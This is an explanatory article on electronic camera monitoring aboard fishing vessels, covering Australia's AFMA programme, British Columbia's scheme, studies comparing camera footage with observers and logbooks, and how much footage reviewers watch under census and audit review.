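# Cameras in place of human observers on fishing vessels

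## Why catch is checked at sea, and what an onboard camera system is

Electronic monitoring (EM) uses onboard cameras, sensors and a position receiver to record fishing for later review ashore. British and European sources call it remote electronic monitoring (REM). Since the 2000s, fishing authorities in North America, Australia, Europe and the Pacific have used it to replace or supplement observers. Observers are independent people the authorities place on vessels to record the catch, the fish the crew throw back and any protected animals the gear harms.

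### What a check at the dock misses

An authority that manages a fishery often sets a catch limit, the weight of each species that the fleet may take in a season, and may divide it among vessels as quotas. The limit is easiest to check at the dock, where a contractor can weigh the fish that vessels bring in to sell. But crews also throw back fish that are too small to sell, worth less than the hold space they would take up, or of a species for which the vessel has no quota left. Managers call these fish discards, and many are dead when they go over the side. If the limit is 100 tonnes, and the fleet lands 100 tonnes and discards another 25, all dead, the landing records show full compliance even though the stock has lost a quarter more than the limit allows.

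Before 2006, boats fishing for groundfish (species that live near the seabed) off British Columbia, Canada, kept their own licence group's target species and threw back other groups' target species, which were often dead. Officials could check the landings, but Stanley, McElderry and colleagues (2009) write in *Monitoring bycatch* that nobody had a reliable way to estimate the discards, which weakened both the stock assessments and the quotas based on them.

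Protected animals caught as bycatch, meaning unintentionally, never reach the dock. A crew that finds a dead dolphin in the net has no lawful market for it and good reason to let it sink. Yet some rules depend on an exact count of these animals. In southern Australia, the federal regulator, the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA), can close a zone to gillnets for 18 months once the number of sea lions killed there reaches a set figure. Longline vessels, which fish with baited hooks along a line, face escalating restrictions if they catch more than one seabird per 100,000 hooks. AFMA's *Australian Fisheries Management Authority Electronic Monitoring Program*, an overview from the programme's launch in 2014–15, sets out both rules. It also describes shark finning, in which the crew cut off the fins and discard the carcass, so landing records do not show how many sharks died or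 of what species.

Without an independent witness, AFMA has only the logbook, the skipper's own legal record of each fishing operation and its catch. Skippers have a reason not to record a dead sea lion, because doing so brings the closure of their own fishing ground closer. Careless errors also matter, because scientists use logbooks to calculate catch per unit of effort (the amount of fish caught with a given number of hooks or hours of fishing). AFMA uses that figure to track tuna stocks and adjust its management, so logbook errors can affect later catch limits.

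Observers count and identify the catch as it comes aboard, note what the crew discard, and record each protected species interaction, meaning physical contact between the vessel or its gear and a protected animal. In *Cost effective monitoring in Australia's tuna longline fisheries*, a presentation to a workshop in Taiwan, AFMA official Gerner (2015) listed the tasks that cameras could not take over. These were weighing and tagging fish, collecting genetic samples and otoliths (ear bones whose growth rings give a fish's age), and gathering what Gerner called human intelligence, the things a person learns by living among a crew.

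### Why authorities looked for a substitute

The first reason on Gerner's list was money. Observers for the tuna longline fisheries cost about A$800,000, half of what AFMA recovered from that industry. The second was safety, since every observer is a member of staff in a dangerous workplace. Space is also a problem, because a boat that takes an observer may need a new survey to certify it for an extra person, and many boats in British Columbia carried a crew of only one or two. For these reasons, observers often cover only a small part of a fleet's fishing. The Australian plan for protecting seabirds, for example, set a minimum monitoring target of 10 per cent of effort in the southern gillnet and hook fishery, which could leave 90 per cent recorded only in logbooks. Crews also behave differently when somebody is watching, and this observer effect makes the observed trips an unreliable sample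 of the rest. Gerner claimed that cameras remove the effect because fishers do not know when anyone is monitoring them, but it would be more exact to say that cameras spread it evenly. The crew know that the cameras are there on every trip, but not which hauls (a haul is one retrieval of the gear, and the usual unit of review) somebody will later choose to watch. If the crew fish more carefully because of the cameras, they have reason to do so on every haul, so the reviewed hauls can fairly represent the rest.

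British Columbia had such a system working across a whole fleet by the spring of 2006. Boat owners had judged full observer coverage too expensive. The Canadian fisheries department offered them tradable individual quotas if they could account for their whole catch, and told them they would lose their fishery if they could not. Fishers and managers spent two years designing the system. Vessels in the hook-and-line and trap fisheries recorded every setting and hauling of the gear on video or took an observer instead, as they did on 17 of the 1,274 trips in the 2008–09 season. Skippers recorded their catch in logbooks, and contractors at the dock counted and weighed the landed fish. Reviewers watched video of about a tenth of each trip's hauls to test the logbooks, but the video did not supply the official catch figures. Reviewers had trouble telling some rockfish species apart on screen, and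 most rockfish die once caught, so crews had to land every one. The dock count then gave the rockfish catch, and the video was needed only to check that none were thrown back. Stanley and colleagues compared the sampled review to police radar traps, which deter speeding without timing every car. Some of them had helped to build the scheme, including McElderry, who worked for the contractor, Archipelago Marine Research. Archipelago Marine Research (2011) put the programme at about 250 camera systems and 11,000 days at sea. Australia chose the company's subsidiary when it went out to tender.

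### One system from end to end

AFMA manages Australia's Commonwealth fisheries, which generally run from three nautical miles offshore to the edge of the country's fishing zone. Its camera programme has run since 2015. Under the programme, a haul goes through the following stages.

Before the vessel sails, a service provider, the company that supplies and installs the equipment, draws up a vessel monitoring plan. The plan sets where the cameras go on that vessel and how the crew must handle the catch in front of them. AFMA has to approve it. Reviewers then look at footage from the first trip after installation and suggest improvements, according to AFMA's *E-monitoring Expansion Frequently Asked Questions*.

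The areas the cameras have to cover depend on the fishing gear. For a tuna longliner, the launch overview called for three views. The first is the water astern, to show whether the crew have put out a tori line, a line with streamers that keeps seabirds off the baited hooks. The second is the water just outside the hauling station, where fish, turtles and birds come up on the line, and the third is the part of the deck where the crew process the catch. On a gillnet boat, which hangs a wall of netting in the water, the outboard view is needed to record heavy animals that can fall out of the net as it leaves the water, before they reach the roller that draws the net aboard. A camera pointed only at the deck would miss them.

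AFMA now says each vessel has three to six cameras. The first tuna boats had three to five, and most had four.

The system must be switched on for every trip, but the cameras record only while the gear is being set or hauled and for a period afterwards. One sensor measures pressure in the hydraulics that drive the winches, and another detects rotation of the drum that holds the line or net. The cameras start when either sensor shows that the gear is moving. They keep recording for 30 to 90 minutes after the machinery stops, depending on the fishing method, because the crew are then sorting and processing the catch, and much of the discarding happens at that stage. The trigger saves storage and keeps the cameras off during the crew's rest hours, but the footage doesn't show what happens to a fish after recording stops. Under the definition in the launch overview, the analyst counts a fish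 as retained if the crew keep it in view of the camera and throw it away later out of view.

All of this runs through a control box, which stores the footage and sensor readings on removable hard drives. In the 2015 installations, according to Gerner, the equipment logged the vessel's position, speed, direction and fishing activity every two seconds. Every hour it sent a report of its data by satellite, with a health statement confirming that it was working normally. The video stayed on board, encrypted, on two-terabyte drives. A monitor in the wheelhouse gives the crew a live view from each camera and lets them run a function test, which AFMA requires before the vessel leaves port. The crew also clean the lenses, which AFMA recommends doing daily because salt, slime and scales can obscure the view.

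Operators send in the drives at their first landing of each month, whatever the length of the trip, and have met their obligation once they hold a post receipt, according to AFMA's *TTMAC Out-of-Session, 19 June 2026 Meeting Record* (2026). (TTMAC is the advisory committee for the tropical tuna fisheries.) Under the original arrangements, operators mailed the drive to AFMA's office in Canberra in a prepaid satchel. Staff there copied it and passed it to the contractor, and a blank drive went back to the boat. So several weeks can pass before anyone watches the footage of a haul.

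Analysts review both sensor data and video. Sensor data take up little space, and under the launch overview analysts were to process them for every trip. The data give the time and place of every set and haul, and show whether any fell inside a closed area and when the system was off. Video takes far longer to review, so analysts watch only a sample, which at the launch was at least one haul in ten for each boat. For each animal on a sampled haul, the analyst notes the species and whether the crew kept it. If they did not, the analyst records how it left: thrown back from the deck, jerked off the hook, cut free, escaped, or tagged and returned. The analyst also records its condition, from dead or damaged through "alive and sluggish" to "alive and vigorous". AFMA then compares these counts with the logbook for the same haul.

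In the last step, AFMA sends the concession holder, the person or company that owns the fishing right, a report after each reviewed trip showing how closely the logbook matched the footage. At the launch the contractor also reported on picture quality, so a crew could learn, for instance, that a badly placed light was making species hard to tell apart. The report is central to the Australian design because the logbook remains the main record of the catch. Reviewers check the logbook against footage from a sample of hauls, and the feedback is meant to make the next logbook more accurate. Managers call this audit review. Under the alternative, census review, somebody watches every recorded haul and the catch figures come from the footage.

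### Position tracking is a separate tool

Most of these vessels also carry a vessel monitoring system (VMS), a name easily confused with that of the camera system, especially because the vessel monitoring plan covers the cameras. The Protected Zone Joint Authority (PZJA), which manages fishing in the Torres Strait between Australia and Papua New Guinea, describes a VMS in its *2026 Black Teatfish Season Vessel Monitoring System Trial Information Booklet* (2025) as a device attached to a vessel to monitor its location, and notes that nearly all Australian fisheries use one. An official ashore can promptly see from the track that a boat has entered a closed area, but the track doesn't show what the boat caught or whether it threw any of the catch overboard.

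EM and VMS both use a satellite receiver to record a vessel's position. AFMA has looked for a way to end this duplication since it launched EM. Its launch overview listed the removal of VMS as a possible long-term result, and Gerner expected EM to replace VMS in the medium term, though he noted that the camera system lacked a VMS unit's ability to communicate. *Australia’s Electronic Monitoring Program*, AFMA's paper for the international commission on southern bluefin tuna, reports that by 2022 trials by the regulator's compliance teams suggested EM could replace VMS in some cases. The trials also showed an advantage of EM, which links each position to sensor readings. AFMA still requires VMS and currently advises fishers that the two systems serve different purposes.

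### How Australia's programme developed

The programme began in 2005, when allegations that gillnet boats were harming endangered Australian sea lions led AFMA to consider cameras. In 2006 AFMA briefly tested systems on boats using three types of gear, to confirm that sensors could detect fishing, that cameras could record it, and that an analyst could interpret the recording afterwards. Pilots followed in the tuna, small pelagic (small schooling fish such as mackerel), Antarctic longline and northern prawn fisheries.

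Before the main commercial trial, AFMA reviewed each type of data its observers collected, asking why the agency needed it, whether a camera could supply it, and whether it could come from another source. Its staff also started from the decisions managers had to make and asked what information each one needed. The trial then put cameras on ten boats in the eastern tuna and billfish fishery for ten months in 2009–10. AFMA chose a mix of steel and fibreglass hulls, forward and aft wheelhouses, and day and night setting and hauling, because a difference in any of these could make a camera layout that worked on one boat fail on another. Observers still sailed on some trips for comparison, and the two records agreed on the species more than 70 per cent of the time. Some gillnetters already needed cameras in practice. World Fishing's *AFMA meeting the new e-monitoring requirements in Australian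 Sea Lion zone* reported that AFMA and a government research body helped 12 operators in the sea lion zone fit them to meet a temporary monitoring order.

AFMA says the pilots and trials together lasted about seven years. Its *E-Monitoring (Eastern Tuna and Billfish Fishery) Direction 2015* (2015), a legal instrument under the Fisheries Management Act 1991, then made cameras compulsory in that fishery. The direction took effect on 18 May 2015 and gave operators until 1 July to have a system installed and running. That year AFMA also made cameras compulsory in the western tuna fishery, the southern gillnet, hook and trap fishery and the small pelagic fishery.

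Not every boat had to carry cameras. The requirement applied to tuna vessels that fished more than 30 days in a season, gillnetters and longliners with automatic baiting machines that fished more than 50, and longliners baited by hand that fished more than 100. AFMA intended these thresholds to bring at least 90 per cent of fishing effort under the cameras. No gillnet boat could fish in the sea lion and dolphin zones off South Australia without a working system. In the eastern tuna fishery, 36 boats met the threshold. AFMA paid for the first installations. Gerner recalled several heated port meetings about privacy, reliability and compliance, but few complaints once the equipment was on board.

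AFMA's explanation of the 2015 direction was optimistic in stating that cameras met all the independent monitoring needs of the eastern tuna fishery and that EM would largely replace observers over time. Gerner's list from the same year shows that the first claim is true only if biological sampling is excluded. By 2022 AFMA itself was writing that EM "is not a panacea" and that staff in port had to collect the samples cameras could not. Observers also still work at sea. AFMA (2026) counted 1,765 observer days in 2025, but that total includes fisheries without cameras, so it cannot show how far cameras have replaced observers where both were an option.

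In the programme's first years, Archipelago's subsidiary was solely responsible for supplying, installing and maintaining the equipment, and it also analysed all the footage. The contract was due to expire and procurement rules barred an extension, so in 2020 AFMA reviewed the arrangement. The review found that some hopes had not been met, including that artificial intelligence would reduce the time analysts spent on footage. It also concluded that one design would not suit every fishery, and that some might need only still images or sensors. With A$10 million of new government money, AFMA decided to write standards instead of buying a complete service. Technical standards would cover the equipment, and each fishery would have its own standards for what the footage had to show.

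Three changes followed, and all of them reached the fleet around the middle of 2026.

In September 2025 the Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) adopted type approval for onboard camera equipment, under which it tests models against its standards and lets operators buy any that pass. Its list of control boxes has seven models from five suppliers, including Archipelago, and six are approved for every Commonwealth fishery. According to AFMA's *Choosing Your E-Monitoring Provider* (2026), the operator chooses a system, negotiates with the provider and pays for upkeep, while AFMA still approves the vessel monitoring plan. Boats with the old Archipelago systems may keep them until they fail. The tuna advisory committee broadly supported the modernisation in June 2026. Of the seven members who commented on the draft rules, four backed them as drafted and three, all from industry, raised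 objections, chiefly about costs and what happens when equipment breaks down at sea.

AFMA also moved the review of footage from the contractor to its own staff, many of them former observers. A main reason, according to AFMA (2026), is that a market with several equipment suppliers needs one review platform that can process data from all of them. AFMA says the software company CVsionAI adapted the platform. The company that installed the cameras no longer reviews the footage, but review and enforcement are now in the same agency, which makes the fishers' questions about access to the footage more pressing.

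The remaining change is the spread of cameras to trawlers, which drag a net and empty it on deck all at once, whereas a longline brings fish up one at a time. AFMA's governing commission decided on the two largest steps in August 2025. AFMA (2025) reports that cameras would become compulsory in the Commonwealth Trawl Sector, off south-eastern Australia, from 1 July 2026, with the support of the industry association and the scientific advisers. The cameras there will at first only check what skippers report about protected species, and AFMA expects to extend them to discards later. Industry and government scientists have helped to set up a separate scheme to collect the biological data that cameras cannot.

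The Northern Prawn Fishery had hosted one of the early pilots, but the industry body, the scientific advisory group and the management committee all declined to support the proposal. The commission went ahead and set the date at 31 March 2027, nine months later than its managers had proposed. It allowed the extra time because observers in that fishery collect some data that cameras cannot, and it did not know which of those data its managers needed. It told the scientific group to work that out by July 2026 and to find an affordable way of collecting the essential data.

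## How well camera records match observers and logbooks

Before cameras go onto prawn trawlers, scientists have to work out which of the data observers now collect managers need, and which a camera can supply. In *Meeting the objectives of fisheries observer programs through electronic monitoring*, Gilman and Zimring (2018) had already identified what cameras could supply on tuna vessels in the western and central Pacific. Both worked for The Nature Conservancy, a conservation group that was running its own camera trials in the region. They also reviewed trials in which observers and cameras recorded the same fishing. These trials measure how closely the two records agree. They cannot show which record is right when the two differ, and matching records may both be wrong in the same way. Gilman and Zimring argue that a match is still enough for a practical decision, because an authority that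 already accepts an observer's figures has no reason to refuse the same figures from a camera.

### Cameras beside observers on tuna vessels

In the Solomon Islands, Hosken and colleagues (2016) put cameras on two longliners that also carried observers and compared the two sets of records for 199 hauls. Counts of the animals caught were close, scoring 0.88 on an index where 1 means identical records, and the species matched for 94 per cent of the catch. Footage reviewers may have confused some similar animals, such as the long-snouted and short-snouted lancetfish.

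Agreement fell when reviewers had to do more than count the catch and identify species. Fish lengths they measured with an on-screen tool were closer to the observers' for bigeye and yellowfin tuna than for albacore and skipjack, which are smaller. Records of shark sex matched for about 76 per cent of males but only 53 per cent of females. Males have visible claspers, but reviewers can recognise a female only by the absence of claspers, which requires a clear view of the underside. The records matched on whether an animal was alive at hauling but not on how badly it was hurt, which Hosken and colleagues attribute to the judgement of individual observers.

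The camera record was clearly better for the number of hooks between floats, which indicates how deep a longline fishes. The observer on one trip had entered 27 for every haul, while reviewers counted haul by haul and got an average of 22.4.

Purse seiners close a net around a whole school of tuna and scoop the fish aboard in bulk. Monteagudo and colleagues (2015) compared observers' records with those of reviewers watching camera footage for 103 hauls, made over four trips on two of these vessels in the Atlantic. The reviewers' estimates of total catch were about 5 per cent lower than the observers', a difference that could be due to chance. But the reviewers recorded a larger share of the catch as skipjack on all four trips, and smaller shares as yellowfin and bigeye on three of them. Scientists assess each species separately, so an accurate total is of limited use to them if the split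 is wrong. Reviewers also counted fewer sharks than observers on every trip. Briand and colleagues (2017) also got lower shark and billfish figures from cameras on French purse seiners, and suspected that crews handled these animals too far from a camera or outside its view.

### Data that still need a person

Gilman and Zimring reviewed the observer forms for two Pacific programmes and found 101 items that the camera systems of the time could not supply. Somebody on the dock could record 45 of these before the vessel leaves, such as the mesh size of a net or the material of a line. Better-placed cameras, special lenses or extra sensors might supply 70, including some of those 45. Neither method would work for three items: tissue samples, the stage of development of the gonads, and details of any vessel that receives fish at sea. On distant-water vessels, which can change crew several times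 in one trip, another five items about the captain and crew may need somebody on board.

The list is too pessimistic about cameras in some places and too optimistic in others. It includes whether a fish is alive at hauling, which reviewers in the Solomon Islands recorded much as observers did. But some of the 70 improvements are speculative, such as a probe that would determine a fish's sex from its hormones.

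The three remaining items out of 101 matter because they include tissue samples such as otoliths. AFMA had replaced observers with cameras in its gillnet, hook and trap fishery off south-east Australia, but it put observers back on those boats in September 2017, mainly to collect biological material for ageing, according to Emery, Noriega and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring congruence between electronic monitoring and logbook data*.

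Observers can take samples ashore if the fish arrive there whole. Alaska Native News' *Shore-Based Observers Strengthen Catch Accounting in Alaska's Pollock Fishery* describes a trial that combined cameras on pollock trawlers, which throw back very little, with observers in the processing plants. The observers recorded length, weight and sex and collected otoliths, according to National Fisherman. They also counted salmon in every landing in the Bering Sea and about 30 per cent of landings in the Gulf of Alaska, because the catch limits for Chinook salmon can close the pollock fishery. Gilman and Zimring suggest that crews could take the samples themselves, as some commercial fishers already do for research bodies.

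Similarly, a reviewer can estimate a fish's weight from its length, but the scales at the dock give a better figure for fish that the crew keep.

### Cameras beside logbooks in Australia

Emery and colleagues at ABARES, the Australian government's research bureau for agriculture and fisheries, compared camera records with logbooks from the first two years of Australia's compulsory camera programme, July 2015 to June 2017. They studied the eastern tuna and billfish fishery, which uses longlines, and the gillnet, hook and trap fishery. Earlier trials had mostly used a few volunteer vessels for a short time, but this comparison included every full-time vessel. The researchers had both the skipper's and the reviewer's count of every species for each haul that reviewers had watched, about 740 hauls in the tuna and billfish fishery and 1,100 in the other.

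If the two records matched perfectly, a graph of the reviewers' counts against the skippers' would be a straight line through zero with a slope of one. Emery and colleagues fitted a line to the real counts:

reviewer's count = a + b × logbook count

The regression of reviewers' counts on crews' counts fitted a line with intercept *a* and slope *b*, with added terms to show whether the line changed between the first year and the second. The two sets of records counted as equivalent if the confidence interval for *a* included or came close to zero and the interval for *b* included or came close to one. A value of *a* above zero means reviewers saw fish on hauls where the crew had logged none. A value of *b* below one means the reviewers' counts rose more slowly than the crews'.

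For fish that longline crews kept, *b* was 1.01, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.06, and the line accounted for 91 per cent of the variation between hauls. In the first year, reviewers counted about five more fish per haul than crews logged, and in the second, between one and two more. For fish that crews threw back, *b* was 0.54, *a* was 4.5, and the line accounted for 51 per cent of the variation. On that line, reviewers found four or five discards on average when a crew logged none, and about 21 when a crew logged 30. Skippers therefore left out a few fish on hauls with few discards, and reviewers missed some on hauls with many.

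The counts for single species show where the gaps came from. These are from the longline hauls that reviewers watched in 2016–17:

| Species | What the crew did | Crew's logbook | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern bluefin tuna | kept | 1,943 | 1,946 |
| Yellowfin tuna | kept | 2,907 | 2,947 |
| Swordfish | kept | 1,709 | 1,763 |
| Rudderfish | kept | 517 | 4 |
| Escolar | kept | 151 | 750 |
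| Yellowfin tuna | discarded | 272 | 87 |
| Blue shark | discarded | 1,716 | 655 |
| Bronze whaler shark | discarded | 218 | 11 |
| Blue marlin | discarded | 93 | 17 |

Tuna and swordfish are large, and the crew bring them aboard one at a time and process them in front of a camera. Skippers also have a reason to log them correctly, because weighing at the dock would expose a false entry.

The mismatches for rudderfish and escolar in the table come mainly from naming. Crews wrote down rudderfish where reviewers wrote escolar, and if the two are added together the totals are 668 and 754. Naming also accounts for part of the gap in discards. Reviewers put fish they could not identify in a general category, including 46 per cent of the discarded tuna and 76 per cent of the discarded marlin, spearfish and sailfish. If a reviewer saw a discarded yellowfin and entered it as "tuna (mixed)", the table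 counts it as missing. Young bigeye and yellowfin are especially hard to tell apart on video. Reviewers miss sharks for a different reason. To avoid injury, crews often cut the line before the shark comes into the camera's view.

In the gillnet fishery the two records agreed well on the main target, gummy shark, with 36,442 in the logbooks and 36,994 on video in the second year. They agreed less well on discards. In the first year crews logged 1,216 draughtboard sharks, about an eighth of the 9,905 that reviewers counted. In the second year they logged 13,855, about two-fifths of the reviewers' 34,986. The logbook form accounted for part of the early gap. Until April 2016 these crews had to log only weights, and the researchers calculated numbers from the average weight of a fish. AFMA was also pressing skippers to record their discards more fully.

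Gillnet catches are also harder to record, both for fishers filling in logbooks and for analysts reviewing footage. Several fish of different species can come over the roller at once, and the gillnet fishery has caught about 210 species, compared with about 90 for the tuna longliners. Logbooks often had too little room to list all the species caught.

At least one of these errors went into the calculation of a catch limit. Crews in the gillnet fishery logged 2,985 elephantfish as kept in the second year, and reviewers counted 3,833. Until 2018, AFMA used the logbook figures to calculate the catch per unit of effort on which it based the elephantfish limit.

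### Protected animals

The two fisheries gave opposite results for protected species. On the gillnetters, reviewers reported between zero and 33 per cent more interactions than crews did. The numbers were so small that the difference could have been chance for nearly every group, so this is weak evidence that the records agree. On the tuna longliners, seabird figures were similar, but crews logged more sharks, marine turtles and marlins (which they may not keep) than reviewers saw. This is surprising because a skipper has reasons to hide such animals. Most likely, the animals dropped off the line or the crew cut them free before they came into camera view. AFMA and its contractor added wide-angle cameras to some vessels in 2016–17, and the gap narrowed slightly.

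Emery and colleagues saw a danger in the feedback reports that skippers receive from the Australian Fisheries Management Authority. If a skipper logs a turtle and the report shows that the person reviewing the footage missed it, the skipper learns that nobody would have noticed had the turtle been left out of the logbook.

Rare animals also pose statistical problems. Off north-eastern New Zealand, scientists estimate how many black petrels bottom longliners catch by extrapolating from monitored fishing. *Comparing results of black petrel capture interactions with bottom longlines* reports lower estimates from observer and camera data together than from observer data alone. In simulations, the estimates were strongly biased when reviewers watched as little of the footage as they do in practice, and the authors concluded that the current models probably overstate the number of petrels caught.

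### Why neither record is the truth

A skipper may misidentify a fish, be too busy to write everything down, or fear the consequences of an honest entry. The footage a reviewer watches may come from a dirty lens or show the wrong part of the boat. Human observers' records aren't definitive either, as the single entry of 27 hooks in the Solomon Islands shows. Observers also have to sleep, and crews sometimes threaten or bribe them. *Patterns of Dolphin Bycatch in a North-Western Australian Trawl Fishery* compared observers with skippers, without using cameras. Observers recorded dolphin catches at more than twice the skippers' rate, so they were clearly needed. But their records had more blanks and errors, and the researchers could use only about 85 per cent of them, against about 90 per cent of the logbook records.

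Many earlier trials had treated the observer as the standard. Emery and colleagues had no observer, and they treated neither the logbook nor the camera reviewer's count as correct. For single species, they divided the difference between the two counts by the larger count. If a crew logged 38 fish and the reviewer counted 53, the difference of 15 is 28 per cent of 53. They reasoned that neither the crew nor the reviewer gains by inventing fish, so the higher count is the better guide.

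Treating the higher count as the correct one works for counting fish but less well for identifying species. If a reviewer records a rudderfish as an escolar, the escolar count is too high even if the total number of fish is right. The reviewers' counts were also not fully independent of the logbook. The contractor compared the two and sometimes had footage watched again when the reviewer had found fewer fish than the skipper. That is sensible quality control, but it would tend to bring the counts closer together, and a reviewer who never saw the logbook might agree with it less often.

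### Five years on the same fleet

*The capability of electronic monitoring to measure logbook reporting performance* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2026) extended the longline comparison to June 2020, covering 2,226 hauls. For the six main tuna and billfish species, camera and logbook counts of fish kept differed by an average of 6 per cent or less. The counts were identical on 74 per cent of hauls with retained bigeye, 70 per cent with yellowfin and 69 per cent with swordfish.

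Logbook and camera counts of discards still did not match. Crews logged more than reviewers saw for five of the six species, and the average gap ranged from 37 per cent for southern bluefin to 119 per cent for striped marlin. (These percentages can exceed 100 because the researchers now divided by the average of the two counts.) For swordfish, the average difference was below 1 per cent, but on half of the hauls with discarded swordfish, one record had none and the other had at least one. The average was small because the crews' omissions and the reviewers' cancelled out.

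Averages across the fleet also hid large differences between vessels. A few crews logged no discards or bycatch, although reviewers saw some on their boats, while other crews' logbooks matched the footage perfectly for some species on every reviewed haul. Emery, Noriega and colleagues reported wide variation between vessels in the gillnet fishery too, in *An evaluation of the reliability of electronic monitoring and logbook data*. These differences can partly make up for the lack of a true record. If one boat's logbook has no discards but reviewers see them, the skipper is probably not recording them. If reviewers count far fewer protected animals on a boat than the crew logged, a badly placed camera is the more likely cause. Scientists can also leave out the doubtful vessels when they calculate catch rates.

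What a gap between camera records and logbooks means depends on the crews. From 2016, researchers tested cameras on longliners in Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia. The Nature Conservancy's *Electronic Monitoring Could Be Key for Data-Poor Longline Fisheries* reports that logbooks there understated catch numbers by up to three times compared with the camera record, and often omitted discarded sharks and turtles. Catch rates from the cameras were comparable to the observers'. Australian longliners used the same gear, but their logbooks were good enough to show what the cameras missed. Their crews had worked under compulsory cameras since 2015, and had logged more discards once the cameras arrived.

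### What one accuracy figure leaves out

The figures that promoters of cameras prefer to quote come from hauls where conditions were good. In Hawaii, Carnes and colleagues (2019) compared cameras with observers on 238 longline hauls. Video reviewers detected 98 per cent of the fish that crews kept but 89 per cent of the whole catch, so the rate for discards alone must have been lower.

In *Data Collectable Using Electronic Monitoring Systems Compared to At-Sea Observers* (2024), Stahl, Tucker and colleagues at NOAA, the US ocean fisheries agency, rated how accurately cameras could supply each item on the forms that observers fill in on the same fleet. The ratings for protected animals rest partly on footage of only 37 turtles, eight whales and dolphins, and a few seabirds. Species identification is highly accurate for sharks within 20 feet (six metres) of the vessel but poor for those that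 crews cut loose further away, as most crews used to do. Since 2024 the regional tuna commission has required vessels with cameras or observers to bring sharks alongside, which should improve the record without any change to the equipment.

Experts also have to judge whether an animal will survive after release. For turtles, this depends on where the hook is and how much line trails from it. Reviewers can usually tell that a turtle is hooked, but often not exactly where in the mouth, and then have to assume the worst. For a dolphin, trailing line longer than the body makes the injury serious. If the line is shorter and nobody can see the hook, experts cannot classify the injury, because a hook in the mouth counts as serious and one elsewhere on the body generally does not.

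Length was also hard to record in Hawaii, where reviewers had no measuring tool like the one in the Solomon Islands and judged a fish's size against a float or a crew member. The Hawaiian cameras were worse at recording seabirds because they cover the deck and rail and record only during hauling, while most birds gather at the stern, where crews use many of their bird-scaring devices while setting the line. The cameras are rated as unable to collect any information on whether a crew used a tori line. Australian longliners are supposed to have a camera covering the water at the stern. Observers in Hawaii also miss some of this activity, since they watch only the first hour of setting. But they can report a turtle almost at once, which matters where each trip has a turtle limit, whereas footage is not available until the vessel returns to port. NOAA Fisheries does not expect cameras to fully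 replace its observers on these vessels.

Any percentage for camera accuracy should therefore be reported with the gear, species and camera position. Emery and colleagues cite two trials with nets that show why. On small gillnet boats in Peru, Bartholomew and colleagues (2018) found that reviewers detected only half of the turtle interactions and struggled to tell individual fish apart once more than 15 lay on deck. In Denmark, Kindt-Larsen and colleagues (2012) found that reviewers recorded more porpoises than the crews did, because the cameras pointed at the place where porpoises dropped out of the net before anyone on board noticed them.

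## How much footage is reviewed, and how an audit works

Electronic monitoring programmes usually record every haul, but reviewers watch only part of the footage. The comparisons between cameras, observers and logbooks all come from hauls that a reviewer watched. The cameras' effect on the other hauls depends on how managers choose the sample and whether crews report more honestly because any haul could be reviewed.

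### How long it takes to watch a haul

A reviewer who has to identify each animal and record what the crew did with it can spend longer on a haul than the crew did. Managers of Alaska's camera programme for hook and pot boats compare the two times, and *How much is enough?* (Pierre, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) gives the ratios for 2020. An hour of catch handling took about 25 minutes to review on one type of sablefish longline and 40 minutes on a halibut longline. On cod longlines it took two hours and 13 minutes, because the catch was more varied and the crews hauled over the stern, where the light was poor at night and the camera filmed the fish from the side. At these rates, if crews spent four hours handling the catch from each of 100 hauls, one reviewer working 40 hours a week would need between six and seven weeks for halibut footage and 22 weeks for cod.

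Faster playback saves some of this time. In a test on Hawaiian longline footage, reviewers watched at four, eight and 16 times normal speed and detected kept fish about equally well at all three speeds. They detected discards best at eight times normal speed. At four times they missed some protected animals, possibly because their attention faded over the longer viewing, and at 16 times they missed only one albatross. Above 16 times the video skipped frames, so a fish could drop off the line without appearing on screen. Reviewers who look only for whales and dolphins have worked well at 10 to 12 times normal speed, so review time depends heavily on what managers ask reviewers to record.

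Someone has to go through every trip to find where each haul begins and ends before anyone can choose which hauls to watch. This work stays the same however small the sample, so halving the review rate saves less than half the total work.

Delays build up before and during review. AGAC, an association of tuna companies with 48 purse seiners, uses cameras to check that crews follow its code of practice. Its hard drives generally reach the reviewing company within two months of a trip ending, but can take from 15 days to 15 months, depending on where the vessel lands. Extracting the data then takes 35 days on average. In a pilot on 50 longliners in Fiji, every trip was meant to be reviewed, but only 44 per cent were. In Chile, where cameras became compulsory on industrial vessels in 2020, three full-time analysts covered a fleet of about 90 boats by watching a tenth of the hauls on each drive,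 and more when they found a breach.

### Census review on the West Coast

Reviewing all the footage, known as census review, avoids sampling error and leaves no unwatched haul where a crew could hide a discard. The Pacific whiting fishery off the US West Coast comes closest to this. Each vessel there fishes against its own quota, and both landings and discards of quota species count towards it, so the authorities required an observer on every trip. NOAA Fisheries' *Fisheries off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Electronic Monitoring Program* (2019) let whiting vessels and boats using fixed gear carry cameras instead. NOAA Fisheries (2022) extended the option to bottom trawlers and to midwater trawlers that fish for other species.

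Review rates differ by gear. NOAA Fisheries' *Electronic Monitoring (EM) Reimbursement Program* (2026) gives a base rate of 100 per cent of hauls for whiting and at least 10 per cent for bottom trawl and for boats that do not trawl. West Coast reviewers identify and weigh only the discards of quota species and of species that the crew may not keep, according to *Electronic Monitoring* (Thom and Braby, 2025), a presentation by two officials of the Pacific States Marine Fisheries Commission. This makes it more practical to watch every haul than it would be if they had to list the whole catch.

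Under NOAA Fisheries' *Draft EM Program Manual* (2019), the operator declares the trip in advance, then sends the logbook to the observer programme and the hard drive to the service provider. While the provider reviews the video, staff make an initial deduction from the vessel's quota account based on the logged discards. The footage is then used to correct the skipper's figure.

### Audit review

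An audit checks the logbook against a sample of the footage. NOAA Fisheries' *Implementation of the Pacific Coast Groundfish Electronic Monitoring Program* (2019) describes the procedure for the West Coast. The cameras record the whole trip, and each haul has the same chance of selection. A reviewer needs to count the discards only on the selected hauls, and the provider compares the count with the logbook. If the two agree within set limits, the logbook figures are accepted for the whole trip. If they do not, reviewers may watch more of the footage, and the cost of the extra review gives the skipper a further reason to log carefully. The agency attributes the success of British Columbia's programme largely to this approach.

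Limits on how far logbook and camera counts of discards may differ are hard to set because the counts can differ for innocent reasons, such as a fish that reviewers could not identify or that left the line out of view. If the limit is tight, honest skippers fail and pay for more review, but if it is loose, a skipper can leave out a few fish on every haul and always pass. NOAA Fisheries' *EM Program Manual* (2022) addresses this with feedback reports to the vessel, a secondary review of the provider's data, and written rules for comparing the two records.

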